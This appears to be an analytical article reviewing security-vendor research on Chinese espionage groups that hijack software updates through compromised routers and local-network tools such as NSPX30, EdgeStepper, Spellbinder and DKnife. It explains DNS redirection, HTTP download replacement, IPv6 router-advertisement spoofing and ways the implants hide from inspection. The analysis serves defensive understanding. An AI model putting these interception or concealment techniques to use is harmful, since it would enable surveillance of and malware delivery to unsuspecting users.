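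The intruders recorded traffic with functions built into Cisco devices and with ordinary monitoring software. Their own tool, JumbledPath, let them start a recording on a remote Cisco device through an intermediate machine, so the commands reached the device from that machine instead of the attackers' own.

In August 2025, the American security agencies and their foreign partners issued a joint advisory on Chinese state-sponsored intrusions, based on investigations in several countries up to July 2025. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that the activity overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon. According to the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), the attackers concentrate on the large backbone routers of major telecoms companies and on provider edge routers, which connect customers to a provider's network. They often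 modify the routers to keep their access, and use the trusted connections between providers to reach other networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warned that Chinese intelligence could use the stolen data to track its targets' communications and movements.

An attacker with full control of a router in one of these positions could probably change customers' DNS answers. But Talos describes the recording of traffic, and the agencies stress long-term access and surveillance. Neither Talos's account of the recordings nor the agencies' summaries of the advisory mention hijacked updates. False updates would add a risk of discovery and might bring little benefit to a group that wants to know whom a person calls, and when.

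At the end of August 2026, the incident response company Sygnia described another case, in which a group it calls Fire Ant compromised routers running IOS XR, the operating system on many of Cisco's carrier-grade machines. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that Fire Ant captured traffic from several Cisco devices and uploaded the recordings to outside servers. It also stole administrators' login details from the server that checks them. Sygnia could not determine how the group first got in.

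Sygnia sees a strong overlap with UNC3886, a China-linked espionage group, but does not make a firm attribution. Mandiant, the Google unit that first described UNC3886, has found no technical overlap between the group and Salt Typhoon, so these are probably two separate efforts to take control of routers.

It is not known whether Fire Ant's victim was an internet provider. Asaf Perlman, Sygnia's director of incident response, declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive the organisation's location or industry. Accounts differ on how far the intruders went. Greig (2026) writes in *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers* that they used the routers to break into other organisations. The Hacker News reports only scanning and connection attempts against connected networks, with no confirmed compromise of those networks. None of these accounts mentions forged DNS answers or hijacked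 updates.

Fire Ant helps explain why a provider might inspect its own equipment and fail to find an implant. Sygnia's investigation started with a tunnel, a private link to another machine, that was active on a router but didn't appear in its configuration or change history. The attackers had altered the command that administrators use to inspect the device so that it left out the tunnel. Another component discarded log messages unless they contained the word "Health". Paganini (2026), in *China-linked Fire Ant Hides Inside Trusted Infrastructure*, adds that one component ran only during odd-numbered hours, apparently to avoid routine inspections.

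## Blackwood and the NSPX30 implant

In January 2024, ESET described another group that infected computers through hijacked updates. ESET named the group Blackwood and believes it has been active since at least 2018. Blackwood's spying implant, NSPX30, also relied on interception after infecting a computer. It sent requests and stolen data to addresses belonging to the Chinese search company Baidu, apparently so that the attackers could intercept them on the way. This traffic is stronger evidence of interception than the QQ downloads of 2020 and 2021, which a compromised server could also explain.

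### Hijacked updates of QQ, Sogou Pinyin and WPS Office

In 2020 ESET saw a surge of attempts to infect one computer in China with the tools of three espionage groups: Evasive Panda, LuoYu and one that ESET calls LittleBear. Some suspicious files on the computer belonged to none of these groups, and they led ESET to NSPX30. Evasive Panda and LuoYu also intercept traffic, so they might have reached the computer from the same point in the network as Blackwood. ESET does not suggest this, and the groups could have targeted the same person independently.

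ESET detected NSPX30 on a small number of computers. The victims included unidentified individuals in China and Japan, a large manufacturing and trading company in China, and the Chinese office of a Japanese engineering and manufacturing corporation. Another victim was a Chinese-speaking person in the United Kingdom who was connected to the network of a well-known public research university. When the attackers lost access to a computer, they tried to infect it again.

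The infections began when programs such as Tencent QQ, Sogou Pinyin and WPS Office fetched updates over unencrypted HTTP. In October 2021, for example, a Tencent component requested a ZIP archive from a qq.com URL and received Blackwood's malware. In other cases, ESET checked the IP addresses against its telemetry and passive DNS records and found that they were associated with legitimate software companies. It had recorded up to millions of connections to some of these addresses and had seen genuine software downloaded from them. The attackers therefore seem to have tampered with the HTTP replies rather than the DNS answers.

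ESET does not explain how the archive got past Tencent's checks. QQUrlMgr, the QQ updater that Evasive Panda abused, would have rejected a file whose hash did not match the one in its instructions. The component that Blackwood abused may have had no such check, or the attackers may have forged the instructions too.

The malicious download was or contained a dropper, a program that writes other malicious files to disk. The dropper ran a genuine component of Rising Antivirus, a Chinese security product, and that component loaded the next malicious file. That file led to an installer, which registered part of NSPX30 as a "namespace provider", an add-on that Windows loads into any program that uses its standard networking functions. The term is probably the source of the first part of NSPX30's name.

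Because Windows loaded the add-on into so many programs, NSPX30 could act differently in each. It changed the exception lists of Chinese antivirus products from inside those products. Inside QQ, it loaded plugins that stole login details, chat logs and contact lists, and that read messages as the program handled them. Another plugin recorded audio conversations in several programs. The code also looked for WeChat, Telegram and Skype. ESET inferred from the code that at least six messaging plugins might exist, but obtained only three.

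### From Project Wood to NSPX30

ESET traced NSPX30's code back to a small backdoor that it calls Project Wood, after a label that recurs in the code. Project Wood could log keystrokes, take screenshots and collect information about the computer and its network. The oldest sample consists of the backdoor and a loader that starts it, both timestamped 9 January 2005.

Malware authors can forge these timestamps, so ESET looked for other signs of the sample's age. The timestamps of the loader and the backdoor are 17 seconds apart, and a second date inside the backdoor matches its timestamp. The loader's timestamp is the later one, as expected, because the loader contains a copy of the backdoor. The developers compressed the dropper with version 1.24 of the compression tool UPX, released in 2003. Records that Microsoft's development tools leave in a program show that they used Visual Studio 6.0,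 released in 1998. ESET considers it unlikely that the attackers manipulated all of this.

The compression tool and Visual Studio fit a 2005 date, but they are weaker evidence than the matching timestamps because a programmer could have used the same old tools years later. A paper published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described the backdoor, without naming it, after attackers had emailed it to a political figure from Hong Kong. ESET dates the paper to September 2011, while Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, dates it to October in its *ProjectWood* entry. The family therefore existed by 2011 at the latest, and 2005 is plausible for its oldest known sample.

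Project Wood's code became the basis for several other implants. One of them, which its authors named DCM in 2008, was the direct ancestor of NSPX30. The Chinese security company Jiangmin first described DCM in 2012, and Tencent described a more developed version in 2016 under the name Dark Specter. By then its operators were intercepting traffic to deliver the installer as a software update, and sending out stolen data in DNS requests addressed to legitimate servers.

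Tencent's researchers reported attackers using false updates in the same year that Citizen Lab told the company about flaws in its browser's update process. Yet five years later, a QQ component fetched Blackwood's archive over HTTP.

ESET last saw DCM in an attack in 2018, and the oldest NSPX30 sample it found dates from June of that year. NSPX30's developers split DCM's code into smaller components and divided the operation into two stages, so that the backdoor arrived only after the first part of the implant requested it. An investigator who found only the first part could not fetch the backdoor by repeating the request from another network.

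The code's age is weak evidence of how old the group is. ESET warns that its history of the code gives an incomplete picture of work by "an unknown number of threat actors", and dates Blackwood only to 2018. A variant of Project Wood appeared in Operation TooHash, a campaign that the security company G DATA described in 2014 and that researchers have since attributed to Gelsemium, another China-aligned group.

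Two later discoveries, neither involving Blackwood, have not made it easier to tell who owns the code. In November 2024 ESET reported a Linux backdoor, FireWood, that is connected to Project Wood. It attributed FireWood to Gelsemium, but with low confidence because several China-aligned groups might share the tool. *Fire in the Woods* (Fishbein, 2025) describes a new FireWood variant that the security company Intezer found in August 2025, with some changes to the code and configuration.

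ESET separated Blackwood from these other users of the code partly by comparing malware. Facundo Muñoz, who discovered NSPX30, presented the case at a conference in Japan in January 2024. According to *JSAC2024 -Day 1-* (2024), a summary by Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, he based the attribution on NSPX30's similarity to another malicious program, PeerYouRat, and on distinctive strings of characters found in both. This is weaker evidence than MgBot provided for attributing the QQ campaign to Evasive Panda. Blackwood may be part of a group that other firms already track under a different name.

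### Requests that only an interceptor could answer

After installation, the NSPX30 component that ESET calls the orchestrator sent an HTTP request to Baidu's website to obtain the backdoor. The request's User-Agent header imitated Internet Explorer on Windows 98, and its URL included information about the orchestrator and the infected computer.

Baidu has no file at such an address, and ESET found that Baidu's server returns the standard "not found" error. On the victims' computers, however, the orchestrator received a file, checked it, extracted and decrypted the backdoor, and ran it. The attackers could easily pick these requests out of ordinary traffic because they appear to come from a 1990s browser, which almost nobody uses to visit Baidu. They could then use the information in the web address to choose which malware to send. The backdoor downloaded its plugins in nearly the same way.

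The program weakly linked to LuoYu that kept requesting a nonexistent file from Baidu may have worked the same way. But Kaspersky did not describe any reply that installed anything, whereas ESET saw the NSPX30 backdoor run and then download plugins. For example, the victim in the United Kingdom received two plugins that collected information and chats from QQ.

The backdoor sent out the data it collected by attaching it to the end of DNS queries for the address of microsoft.com. In the example that ESET published, the first query went to an address in a block of 256 that Baidu owns, and each later query went to the next address in the block. Baidu runs DNS servers at some of these addresses, including its public resolver, but the first address had no DNS service when ESET checked. The attackers could recognise the queries by their destination, a fixed identifier and the extra data, and forward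 them to their own server.

The attackers also seem to have used these queries to learn how to reach the backdoor. It waited for commands on a port, a numbered channel that Windows assigned when the backdoor started, so its operators couldn't know the number in advance. ESET believes that they had the backdoor send its queries from the same port, so that anyone who intercepted a query could see the computer's IP address and the port to send commands to. This may also have helped the commands get through home routers, which often accept incoming packets on a port that has recently sent something out.

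An attacker-on-the-side could have done all of this by copying the DNS queries and answering before Baidu's real error message arrived, so the design doesn't show whether Blackwood could block traffic.

ESET observed the hijacked downloads, the orchestrator's successful requests and the delivery of plugins. It inferred that someone collected the stolen data, because interception clearly worked for data sent to the victims' machines. ESET also inferred that there was a network implant, and this inference is strong in the broad sense that something on the network path must have answered the requests.

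A compromised server is a poor alternative explanation, because the attackers would have needed to control Baidu's web servers as well as the update systems of the companies behind QQ, Sogou and WPS Office. They would also have had to collect packets sent to Baidu addresses that offered no DNS service. Dark Reading's *Newly ID'ed Chinese APT Hides Backdoor in Software Updates* rules out a breach at the software makers. That is probably right, but the Baidu traffic shows only that the attackers intercepted traffic after the infection. They likely intercepted the updates too, since attackers who could answer a victim's request to Baidu could have answered an unencrypted update request from the same position in the network.

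Because the implant sent everything to Baidu, a list of known malicious servers would not have caught its traffic, as with the poisoned domain names in the 2023 provider case. A company could still have noticed the Windows 98 browser or DNS queries that bypassed its own resolver. Blocking DNS queries to outside resolvers would have stopped some of them, but ESET also saw the backdoor use two ports that DNS does not normally use.

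### Where the interception took place

No one has recovered the tool that intercepted Blackwood's traffic, but ESET argues that the interception probably took place near the victims rather than at a Chinese internet provider.

ESET concludes that a Chinese provider was probably not responsible, since the interception worked on victims in Japan and the United Kingdom, whose traffic to Baidu may not cross one. Part of Baidu's network is outside China, and some of the addresses in the block that received the stolen data seem to use anycast, in which servers in different parts of the world share one IP address. The network delivers each packet to one of these servers, usually one that is nearby in network terms, so queries from London and Tokyo to the same address could end up in different countries. An attacker next to one of Baidu's sites would miss the traffic to the others, while an attacker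 next to the victim would see all of that victim's queries.

Anycast is a good reason to doubt that the attackers were positioned next to Baidu's network. Internet providers generally do not exchange routes for blocks smaller than 256 addresses, so if some addresses in Baidu's block are anycast, the others probably are too, including those that don't host a DNS service. But the orchestrator requested the backdoor from Baidu's website, which has a different address, so for that request the argument relies only on Baidu having infrastructure abroad.

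The argument against interception at a Chinese provider is weaker. ESET writes that foreign victims' traffic "may not" cross one, but gives no measured routes from the victims' networks to Baidu. Traffic from Japan or Britain to a Chinese company could have gone through China even though Baidu had servers elsewhere, because routing depends on agreements between networks as well as on distance.

The victims might also have sent their own traffic to China. Many Chinese speakers abroad use VPN programs such as QuickFox to reach services that work only inside China, and all or part of their traffic then enters the internet there. If the person at the British university used one, an attacker at a Chinese provider could have intercepted the requests. ESET does not discuss this possibility. It would be a strange coincidence if every foreign victim had used such a VPN, but there were few of them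 and all of them used Chinese software.

The argument also barely applies to the victims in China, who make up much of the list. Their traffic to Baidu would normally have crossed a Chinese provider, where an attacker could have intercepted it. ESET gives no reason why Blackwood must have used the same position everywhere. The group could have used a provider in China and routers abroad.

Even if the interception happened near the victims, it could have happened at their internet providers rather than inside their own networks. Traffic passing through a British or Japanese provider has not yet divided between Baidu's sites. To narrow the location down to an implant on the victims' routers or gateways, ESET relied on comparison with other groups. It cited its own experience with Evasive Panda and TheWizards, another China-aligned group, and research on router implants attributed to BlackTech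 and Mustang Panda.

Later findings have weakened half of that comparison. Volexity showed that Evasive Panda had forged DNS answers from inside an internet provider in 2023. ESET later described TheWizards using SLAAC spoofing, in which a computer on the local network poses as a router to the machines around it. Neither technique involves malware on the victim's router. ESET's guess remains reasonable because the BlackTech and Mustang Panda cases show that China-aligned groups had router implants at the time, but an attack from inside a provider or from an infected computer on the same network would fit the published evidence about as well.

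A laptop that moved between networks could have helped to show where the attackers were. If they were on a victim's home router, NSPX30 would have lost contact with them when the owner connected elsewhere. Its requests to Baidu would have received only error messages, and the data it stole would have gone to Baidu's servers without the attackers seeing it. If it kept working at home, at the office and while travelling, the attackers must have been further away or in several places. ESET reports that Blackwood sometimes lost access to computers and tried to infect them again, but not whether this happened after their owners had changed networks.

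### Reports from 2025 and 2026

There has been little news of Blackwood since 2024. Malpedia's *NSPX30* lists three sources on the implant, all from January 2024: ESET's analysis, Muñoz's conference talk and a post by the security company SonicWall about a new Blackwood loader. SonicWall's post appeared four days after ESET's, too early to show how the group reacted to its exposure in the following months.

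The Hacker News' *EdgeStepper Implant Reroutes DNS* (2025) lists Blackwood among the China-affiliated groups that adopted interception "in the last two years". That date is misleading for Blackwood, because ESET had recorded a hijacked QQ download in October 2021 and DCM's operators were already using the method by 2016. The article also reports that ESET was tracking ten active China-aligned groups that had hijacked software updates, but it doesn't name them all, so it is unclear whether Blackwood was one of them.

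ESET saw more interception by China-aligned groups between April and September 2025. Its *APT Activity Report Q2 2025–Q3 2025* gives PlushDaemon, SinisterEye, Evasive Panda and TheWizards as examples but doesn't mention Blackwood. This is weak evidence that Blackwood had stopped, since the report covers only selected activity. Blackwood could also have replaced NSPX30 once the implant became public, because anyone who had read ESET's analysis could search their network records for the implant's strange requests to Baidu.

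## PlushDaemon's router implant, EdgeStepper

In the Blackwood case, ESET suspected that an implant on the victims' routers or gateways was intercepting their traffic, but it never found one. In November 2025 it published an analysis of such an implant, EdgeStepper, used by a different China-aligned group called PlushDaemon. ESET (2025) had first described the group that January. PlushDaemon has been active since at least 2018 and gets into most of its targets' computers by hijacking updates to Chinese programs.

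ESET's *Chinese PlushDaemon group compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2025) credits the discovery to Facundo Muñoz, who had also investigated the QQ and NSPX30 cases. While studying PlushDaemon in 2024, ESET noticed a file on VirusTotal that contained two of the group's domain names. The file, called bioset, had earlier been on a server that several different attackers had probably broken into. On the day someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a researcher posted on Twitter that a directory on that server was open to the public. ESET thinks the implant was probably uploaded by a researcher who found it there, rather than taken from a victim's router.

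There is good evidence that the file belongs to PlushDaemon. Tools that work with SlowStepper, a backdoor that ESET believes only this group uses, connect to servers under the same parent domain as EdgeStepper's. The file also contains unused, leftover test settings with a domain name that leads to a server ESET had seen sending malicious updates in 2021 and 2022.

### How the implant redirects DNS queries

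PlushDaemon first has to take over a router or similar device that carries the target's traffic. ESET thinks the group probably does this by exploiting a software flaw or logging in with a weak or default password. Many routers ship with a well-known administrator password, and if the owner never changes it, anyone who can reach the login page can use it. A software flaw can let an attacker run commands without a password until the owner installs a fix.

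The device can belong to someone other than the victim. ESET describes it as one to which the target "might connect", which could include a hotel's router, although ESET gives no such example.

When EdgeStepper starts, it decrypts a settings file that contains its listening port and the domain name of the attackers' DNS server. The encryption is weak because the developers used a default value from GoFrame, a public programming library, as the key. EdgeStepper then changes the router's firewall rules to redirect ordinary DNS queries from devices behind the router to itself. It checks that each message is well-formed DNS, forwards it to the attackers' server and returns the reply to the device that sent the query.

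The rules apply to queries sent to any resolver, so choosing a public one doesn't help, as in the 2023 provider case. The real resolver never receives the query, so the attackers don't have to reply before it does, and a traffic recording would contain no duplicate reply.

The attackers' server checks whether the domain name in a query is related to software updates and, if so, returns the address of the hijacking node. Some of the group's servers both answer queries and hijack updates, so they return their own address. ESET doesn't describe the replies to other queries, but they are presumably correct, since victims would otherwise lose access to ordinary websites and look for a fault.

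CATCHDNS, the implant that Volexity recovered from a firewall, kept its target domains in its own settings, so Volexity could read them. EdgeStepper has no such list, so PlushDaemon can target another program by changing its server, without touching the routers, and an analyst who has only the implant can't tell which programs are targeted. The attackers can also see every domain name that devices behind the router look up through ordinary DNS, which could be useful for spying even if nobody there uses a program they can hijack.

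This design also makes the whole network depend on the attackers' server. ESET describes no fallback, so if that server failed, most devices behind the router would probably be unable to find any website. An administrator monitoring traffic outside the router could notice that all its DNS queries were going to one unfamiliar server.

### The Sogou Pinyin update

ESET most closely studied the hijacking of updates for Sogou Pinyin, a typing program. The program looks up the address of a Sogou server that provides update information. EdgeStepper forwards the query to the attackers' DNS server, which replies with the address of the hijacking node. Sogou Pinyin then sends its update request to that node over plain HTTP.

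The node replies with an instruction to download a DLL, a file of program code that other programs can load, from an address on another Sogou server. The file's name begins with "popup" and includes a version number. To download it, Sogou Pinyin looks up the second server, and the attackers' DNS server again returns the address of the hijacking node. The node sends a file with the expected name, but the file is LittleDaemon, the first of PlushDaemon's downloaders.

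The forged instruction used Sogou's domain name, though it could have pointed directly to the attackers' own server. Sogou's name makes the download look normal and would get past an updater that only accepts files from its maker's domain, but ESET doesn't say whether Sogou Pinyin has such a rule. ESET also doesn't mention the program checking a hash or signature before it runs the file.

ESET published traffic recordings of both the forged instruction and the malicious download. This is much better evidence of how the attack worked than in the QQ case, where ESET never had a copy of the instructions. ESET doesn't say whether it made the recordings on a victim's network or in its own tests. ESET also found a version of LittleDaemon named like an installer for Sogou Wubi, another typing program, and reports that PlushDaemon hijacks many other popular Chinese programs in similar ways.

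### From LittleDaemon to SlowStepper

LittleDaemon is a small Windows program that does not stay on the computer after a restart. If SlowStepper is not already running, LittleDaemon requests a second downloader, DaemonicLogistics, over HTTP, decrypts it and runs it in memory. Some versions of LittleDaemon then delete themselves. The request for DaemonicLogistics can go to a genuine Sogou or Baidu domain name, so it only works while the attackers are redirecting the victim's traffic.

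DaemonicLogistics installs SlowStepper. It sends the hijacking node the computer's Windows version and the hardware number of its network adapter. ESET thinks the node uses the hardware number to identify the machine. The node replies with an HTTP status code. Websites use these three-digit codes to report the result of a request, such as 404 for a missing page, but DaemonicLogistics treats them as commands. Code 207, for example, makes it check for 360 Total Security, a Chinese antivirus product, and download SlowStepper only if the antivirus isn't running. Another code makes it download and run an additional program, but the node never sent that code in ESET's tests.

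In those tests, the server sent code 207 and then a code that started the download. SlowStepper arrived in two files whose first bytes imitated a ZIP archive and a GIF image. DaemonicLogistics saved the first file as a GIF in a folder named after Tencent's QQ updater. PlushDaemon's server sent the backdoor to ESET's researchers even though they were not its intended victims, whereas Kaspersky could not get the next stage of Evasive Panda's malware from that group's server. PlushDaemon may have selected its victims mainly by choosing which routers to infect. If so, anyone using Sogou Pinyin behind an infected router could have received SlowStepper.

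SlowStepper is a backdoor with a toolkit of about 30 modules. ESET found versions compiled between January 2019 and June 2024. The modules can steal browser passwords and saved Wi-Fi passwords, search the disk for documents, record the screen and take photos with the computer's camera. Several collect data from WeChat, and others target Telegram and DingTalk, a Chinese workplace messaging program. The attackers kept the toolkit on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. ESET recovered many of the modules before the account became private.

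The backdoor can also be operated away from the infected router. NSPX30 needed someone to keep intercepting its traffic, but SlowStepper finds its own servers. It queries a public resolver for a DNS text record of a domain the attackers own, which contains an encrypted list of up to ten server addresses. If the backdoor can't connect to the server it picks, it tries a second domain. ESET worked this out from a reduced, "Lite" version of SlowStepper. If the full version works the same way, the attackers could still control a laptop infected at the office after its owner took it home, and cleaning the office router would not remove the backdoor.

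### The victims

ESET lists six places where PlushDaemon has infected individuals or organisations through malicious updates since 2019.

| Place | Years | Organisations that ESET describes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2019 | Not described |
| Taiwan | 2021 and 2024 | Not described |
| China | 2021–2024 | A university in Beijing and a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer |
| Hong Kong | 2023 | Not described |
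| New Zealand | 2023 | Not described |
| Cambodia | 2025 | A company in the automotive sector and a branch of a Japanese manufacturing company |

ESET doesn't say how many victims there were or link individual victims to EdgeStepper. The version it analysed may be too recent for the American case in 2019. The developers' name for the program ends in "v2", and the domain name in its settings includes the digits 20221202, probably a date in December 2022. The group may have used an earlier version or a different tool to redirect the traffic in that case.

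According to ESET's activity report for April to September 2025, PlushDaemon targeted the Cambodian offices of a Japanese company and a large multinational in June. The multinational, which may be the automotive company in the table, works on projects in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and has invested heavily in Cambodia's oil and gas sector. Two months before the attacks, news emerged that Chinese companies would help build the country's largest oil refinery, at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion. ESET suggests that the attackers may have wanted to learn more about these dealings. The timing is consistent with that, but ESET doesn't report what they searched for or took.

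### The attack on a South Korean VPN service

PlushDaemon reached users in South Korea and Japan through a supply-chain compromise, but ESET found no malicious updates in either country. In May 2024 ESET detected malicious code in a Windows installer that South Korean users had downloaded from the website of IPany, a South Korean VPN service. The attackers had replaced the genuine installer with one that installed both the VPN program and SlowStepper.

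The earliest victims in ESET's records were in Japan in November 2023 and China in December 2023. If they also got the malicious installer from IPany's website, it was probably there for about six months. In South Korea, several users tried to install it on the networks of a semiconductor company and an unidentified software developer. ESET told IPany's developer, and the installer was removed from the site.

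The site offered the download over HTTPS, but that didn't help because the attackers had replaced the file at its source. ESET doesn't say how they got access to the site, although it has seen the group exploit flaws in web servers elsewhere. It found nothing on the download page that selected visitors by country or IP address, and concluded that any IPany user might have been a target. The replaced installer reached people whose routers PlushDaemon didn't control, but it gave the group less choice over whom it infected.

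### Could PlushDaemon compromise targets anywhere?

ESET concludes that EdgeStepper and the downloaders give PlushDaemon "the capability to compromise targets anywhere in the world". The group doesn't need access to an internet provider or traffic that passes through China, since it can use routers with weak passwords in any country. But the attack works only if the target's router, software and update process all allow it.

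The EdgeStepper sample runs only on MIPS processors, which are common in routers, though many routers use ARM processors instead. This may not limit the group much, because the developers wrote EdgeStepper in Go, a programming language that makes it fairly easy to build a version for another processor. Criminals already infect both types of router in large numbers. The Hacker News' *KadNap Malware Infects 14,000+ Edge Devices to Power Stealth Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes malware with no known link to PlushDaemon that had spread to over 14,000 devices, mainly Asus routers. More than 60 percent of them were in the United States.

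PlushDaemon needs a router that its particular target uses, whereas KadNap's operators could use almost any router, because they sell access to the infected devices as a way to hide the source of internet traffic. An organisation that updates its equipment and keeps the administration page off the internet would be much harder to reach, though an employee's home router might be easier. The target's computer also has to send its DNS queries unencrypted and outside a VPN, or EdgeStepper would miss them.

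The target must also use Windows, since all the malware ESET describes in this chain is for Windows, and must have a program whose updates PlushDaemon can imitate. ESET mentions only Chinese programs, so the tools can reach people in any country, but mainly those who use Chinese software, such as Chinese speakers abroad and foreign companies with offices in China. ESET doesn't say which programs the American and New Zealand victims were using.

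LuoYu, the group behind WinDealer, seems to have a similar limitation. ESET, which calls the group SinisterEye, writes that it mostly exploits "outdated update protocols of Chinese software", but that in some cases it appears to have replaced program files during download, so it does not seem restricted to a fixed set of updates. ESET does not report PlushDaemon replacing downloads this way, although the group's DNS server could in principle redirect requests to any website that offers programs over plain HTTP.

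Finally, the program has to accept an update without proof of who made it. Properly checked HTTPS or publisher signatures would stop the attack at this step, as they would have in the 2023 provider case. PlushDaemon would still control the router, but it could not use that program's updates to install SlowStepper.

### The missing components

ESET thinks PlushDaemon probably installs other components on devices besides EdgeStepper, but it has no samples of them. ESET does not name any router model or describe examining an infected router, so owners can't tell which software flaw to fix, if the group uses one.

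It is also unclear whether restarting a router removes EdgeStepper. ESET describes nothing in the program that would start it again, so another component may do this. KadNap, for example, adds a scheduled task to the router that downloads and runs its installation script every hour, according to The Hacker News.

LittleDaemon can request DaemonicLogistics from a numerical IP address as well as from the Sogou and Baidu domain names. EdgeStepper could not redirect a request to the numerical address, because it requires no DNS query. PlushDaemon may have controlled the server at that address, or it may have had a second tool on the router that intercepted web traffic directly. ESET does not say who controlled the address.

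## Two toolkits for local networks and gateways, Spellbinder and DKnife

PlushDaemon needs control of a router before it can hijack updates, but TheWizards, another China-aligned group, can do it from an ordinary Windows computer with a tool called Spellbinder. ESET published an analysis of Spellbinder in April 2025. In February 2026 Cisco Talos described DKnife, a much larger toolkit that runs on routers and gateways, and found signs that it is related to Spellbinder.

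### A computer that poses as a router

ESET came across TheWizards in 2022, when the Sogou Pinyin typing program downloaded a suspicious file named after one of the program's own components. The file led ESET to a backdoor, which it named WizardNet, and then to Spellbinder. The attackers were using a slightly changed version of Spellbinder in 2023 and 2024.

To use Spellbinder, the attackers first need control of one Windows computer on the target's network. ESET doesn't say how they get it. The attackers then copy over a package disguised as AVG antivirus. A genuine AVG program in the package loads a malicious file, which starts Spellbinder in memory. They also install WinPcap, a legitimate library for capturing network traffic.

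Spellbinder exploits IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Many local networks still use only the older version, IPv4, but Windows has IPv6 turned on by default and starts using it when a router offers it by broadcasting a message called a router advertisement. Computers that receive the message give themselves an IPv6 address and send their IPv6 traffic through that router, without anyone approving the change. This process is called stateless address autoconfiguration (SLAAC).

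Spellbinder broadcasts such a message five times a second, listing the infected computer as the router. The message also gives the addresses of two DNS resolvers. Both belong to China Telecom's network, but neither seems to answer DNS requests from the internet, and ESET found no evidence that either is a genuine resolver. The attackers don't need a server at those addresses, because the queries pass through the infected computer, where Spellbinder can answer them. LuoYu's backdoor, WinDealer, also sent messages to China Telecom addresses where its operators probably had no server.

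If a query's domain name is on Spellbinder's built-in list, Spellbinder returns the address of the attackers' hijacking node. ESET doesn't describe what happens to other queries. Windows probably gets no reply and tries its usual resolver, so other websites would still work. The false answer contains an IPv4 address, so the victim's computer connects to the hijacking node through the network's real router. An administrator could find that connection in the firewall's logs, but would have to know which address to look for.

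This method was well known before TheWizards used it. The IETF, the internet's standards body, discussed the problem as early as 2008, and Alec Waters described it in detail in 2011 as the "SLAAC Attack". Administrators can set many office switches to discard router advertisements that don't come from a real router. But administrators of IPv4 networks may not think to protect them against IPv6 messages, and ESET describes this misconfiguration as commonly overlooked.

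An attacker who has already infected one computer can use Spellbinder to reach others without stealing passwords or finding flaws in Windows. Even a fully patched computer is exposed if one of its programs has an unsafe updater. But Spellbinder can't reach computers on other networks, because routers don't forward its advertisements.

### The hijacked QQ update and WizardNet

Spellbinder's list includes domains of Tencent, Baidu, the office software company Kingsoft, the phone maker Xiaomi, the security company Qihoo 360, and video services such as Youku and iQIYI. The list shows which domains the attackers hoped to hijack, but not whether they succeeded. ESET describes malicious Windows updates in any detail only for Sogou Pinyin and Tencent QQ.

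In the 2024 case, QQ sent an HTTP request to a Tencent domain for browser updates. Spellbinder had already answered the DNS query for that domain, so the request went to the hijacking node. The node replied with a version number, a link to an archive and the archive's hash. QQ downloaded the archive and loaded a malicious file from it.

The link contained the IP address of the attackers' server. PlushDaemon had used Sogou's domain name in its forged instructions, but this part of QQ evidently accepted downloads from outside Tencent's domains. The reply also had a "Sign" field, which the attackers left empty, so if Tencent intended it for a signature, QQ didn't require one. By then ESET had publicised the similar weakness in QQUrlMgr, the QQ updater that Evasive Panda abused.

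The malicious file does nothing unless the program that loaded it has "QQ" in its name, so an analyst who ran it separately might think it was harmless. When QQ loads it, the file downloads an encrypted package containing WizardNet. The code that starts WizardNet first disables two Windows security functions, one that lets antivirus products scan code in memory and one that records events.

WizardNet has only five commands. Three load, run and unload extra modules, which stay in memory, and another sends the attackers details of the computer, including which security products are running. ESET doesn't describe any of the modules, so it isn't known what the group does on a computer after infecting it. WizardNet connects to its own server, so it should keep working after a victim takes a laptop to another network.

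TheWizards has been active since at least 2022. It has targeted individuals, gambling companies and organisations that ESET could not identify, in the Philippines, Cambodia, the United Arab Emirates, mainland China and Hong Kong. ESET doesn't say how many victims there were or which of them the group reached with Spellbinder.

### DKnife's seven components

Cisco Talos found DKnife while looking for samples of DarkNimbus, a backdoor for Windows and Android. A Linux program that contacted the same server as DarkNimbus downloaded an archive containing a complete interception toolkit. Dates and other metadata in the files suggest that attackers have used DKnife since at least 2019. Its servers were still active in January 2026.

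| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| dknife | Inspects traffic and carries out most of the attacks |
| postapi | Sorts the collected data and sends it to the attackers |
| sslmm | Tries to decrypt web and email traffic by posing as the real server |
| mmdown | Downloads malicious Android apps for use in attacks |
| yitiji | Creates a false device on the local network, from which victims download malware |
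| remote | Connects the router to the attackers' private network |
| dkupdate | Updates the toolkit and keeps the other components running |

The main component uses deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of packets as well as their addresses. It alerts the attackers when someone makes a WeChat call, looks up a train ticket, opens a dating app or uses the encrypted messaging app Signal. It recognises most of these activities from the domain names and web addresses that a device requests. Talos doesn't suggest that it can read Signal messages.

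DKnife can also interfere with security software without running on the victim's computer. When it recognises traffic from 360 Total Security or Tencent's PC management program, it can drop the traffic or send a forged message that breaks the connection. NSPX30, Blackwood's implant, had to run on the computer to get around antivirus products.

DKnife's components run on Linux devices with x86-64 processors, which are common in servers and larger gateways but rare in home routers. Their settings include options for PPPoE, a protocol that many broadband providers use to log customers in. DKnife also tries to fetch a list of connected users, probably from a router's management page, and can use a watchlist of subscribers. A home router normally has only one subscriber, so the developers probably intended DKnife for equipment that serves many customers, such as the gateway of an internet provider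 or an apartment building. Talos describes the targets only as routers and edge devices.

Talos got DKnife from the attackers' server rather than from an infected router, and it doesn't explain how the attackers break into routers. Talos reports that DKnife's installer adds itself to a script that Linux runs at startup, so restarting the device would not remove DKnife.

### Replacing program downloads

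DKnife can replace a program while someone is downloading it over plain HTTP. The attackers write rules that match requests by website, web address and browser type. When a request matches and the file is a program, an archive or an Android app, DKnife answers with a redirect, a standard HTTP reply that sends the browser or updater to a different address. The attackers can also set how long a rule stays active and how long DKnife must wait before trying the same victim again. As with CATCHDNS, a second download attempt might therefore bring the genuine file.

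With this method, the attackers don't need to imitate a program's update instructions. They can also target someone who clicks a download link in a browser, if the website serves the file over HTTP. Cisco Talos worked out from DKnife's code how the rules operate, because the file containing them was missing from the archive.

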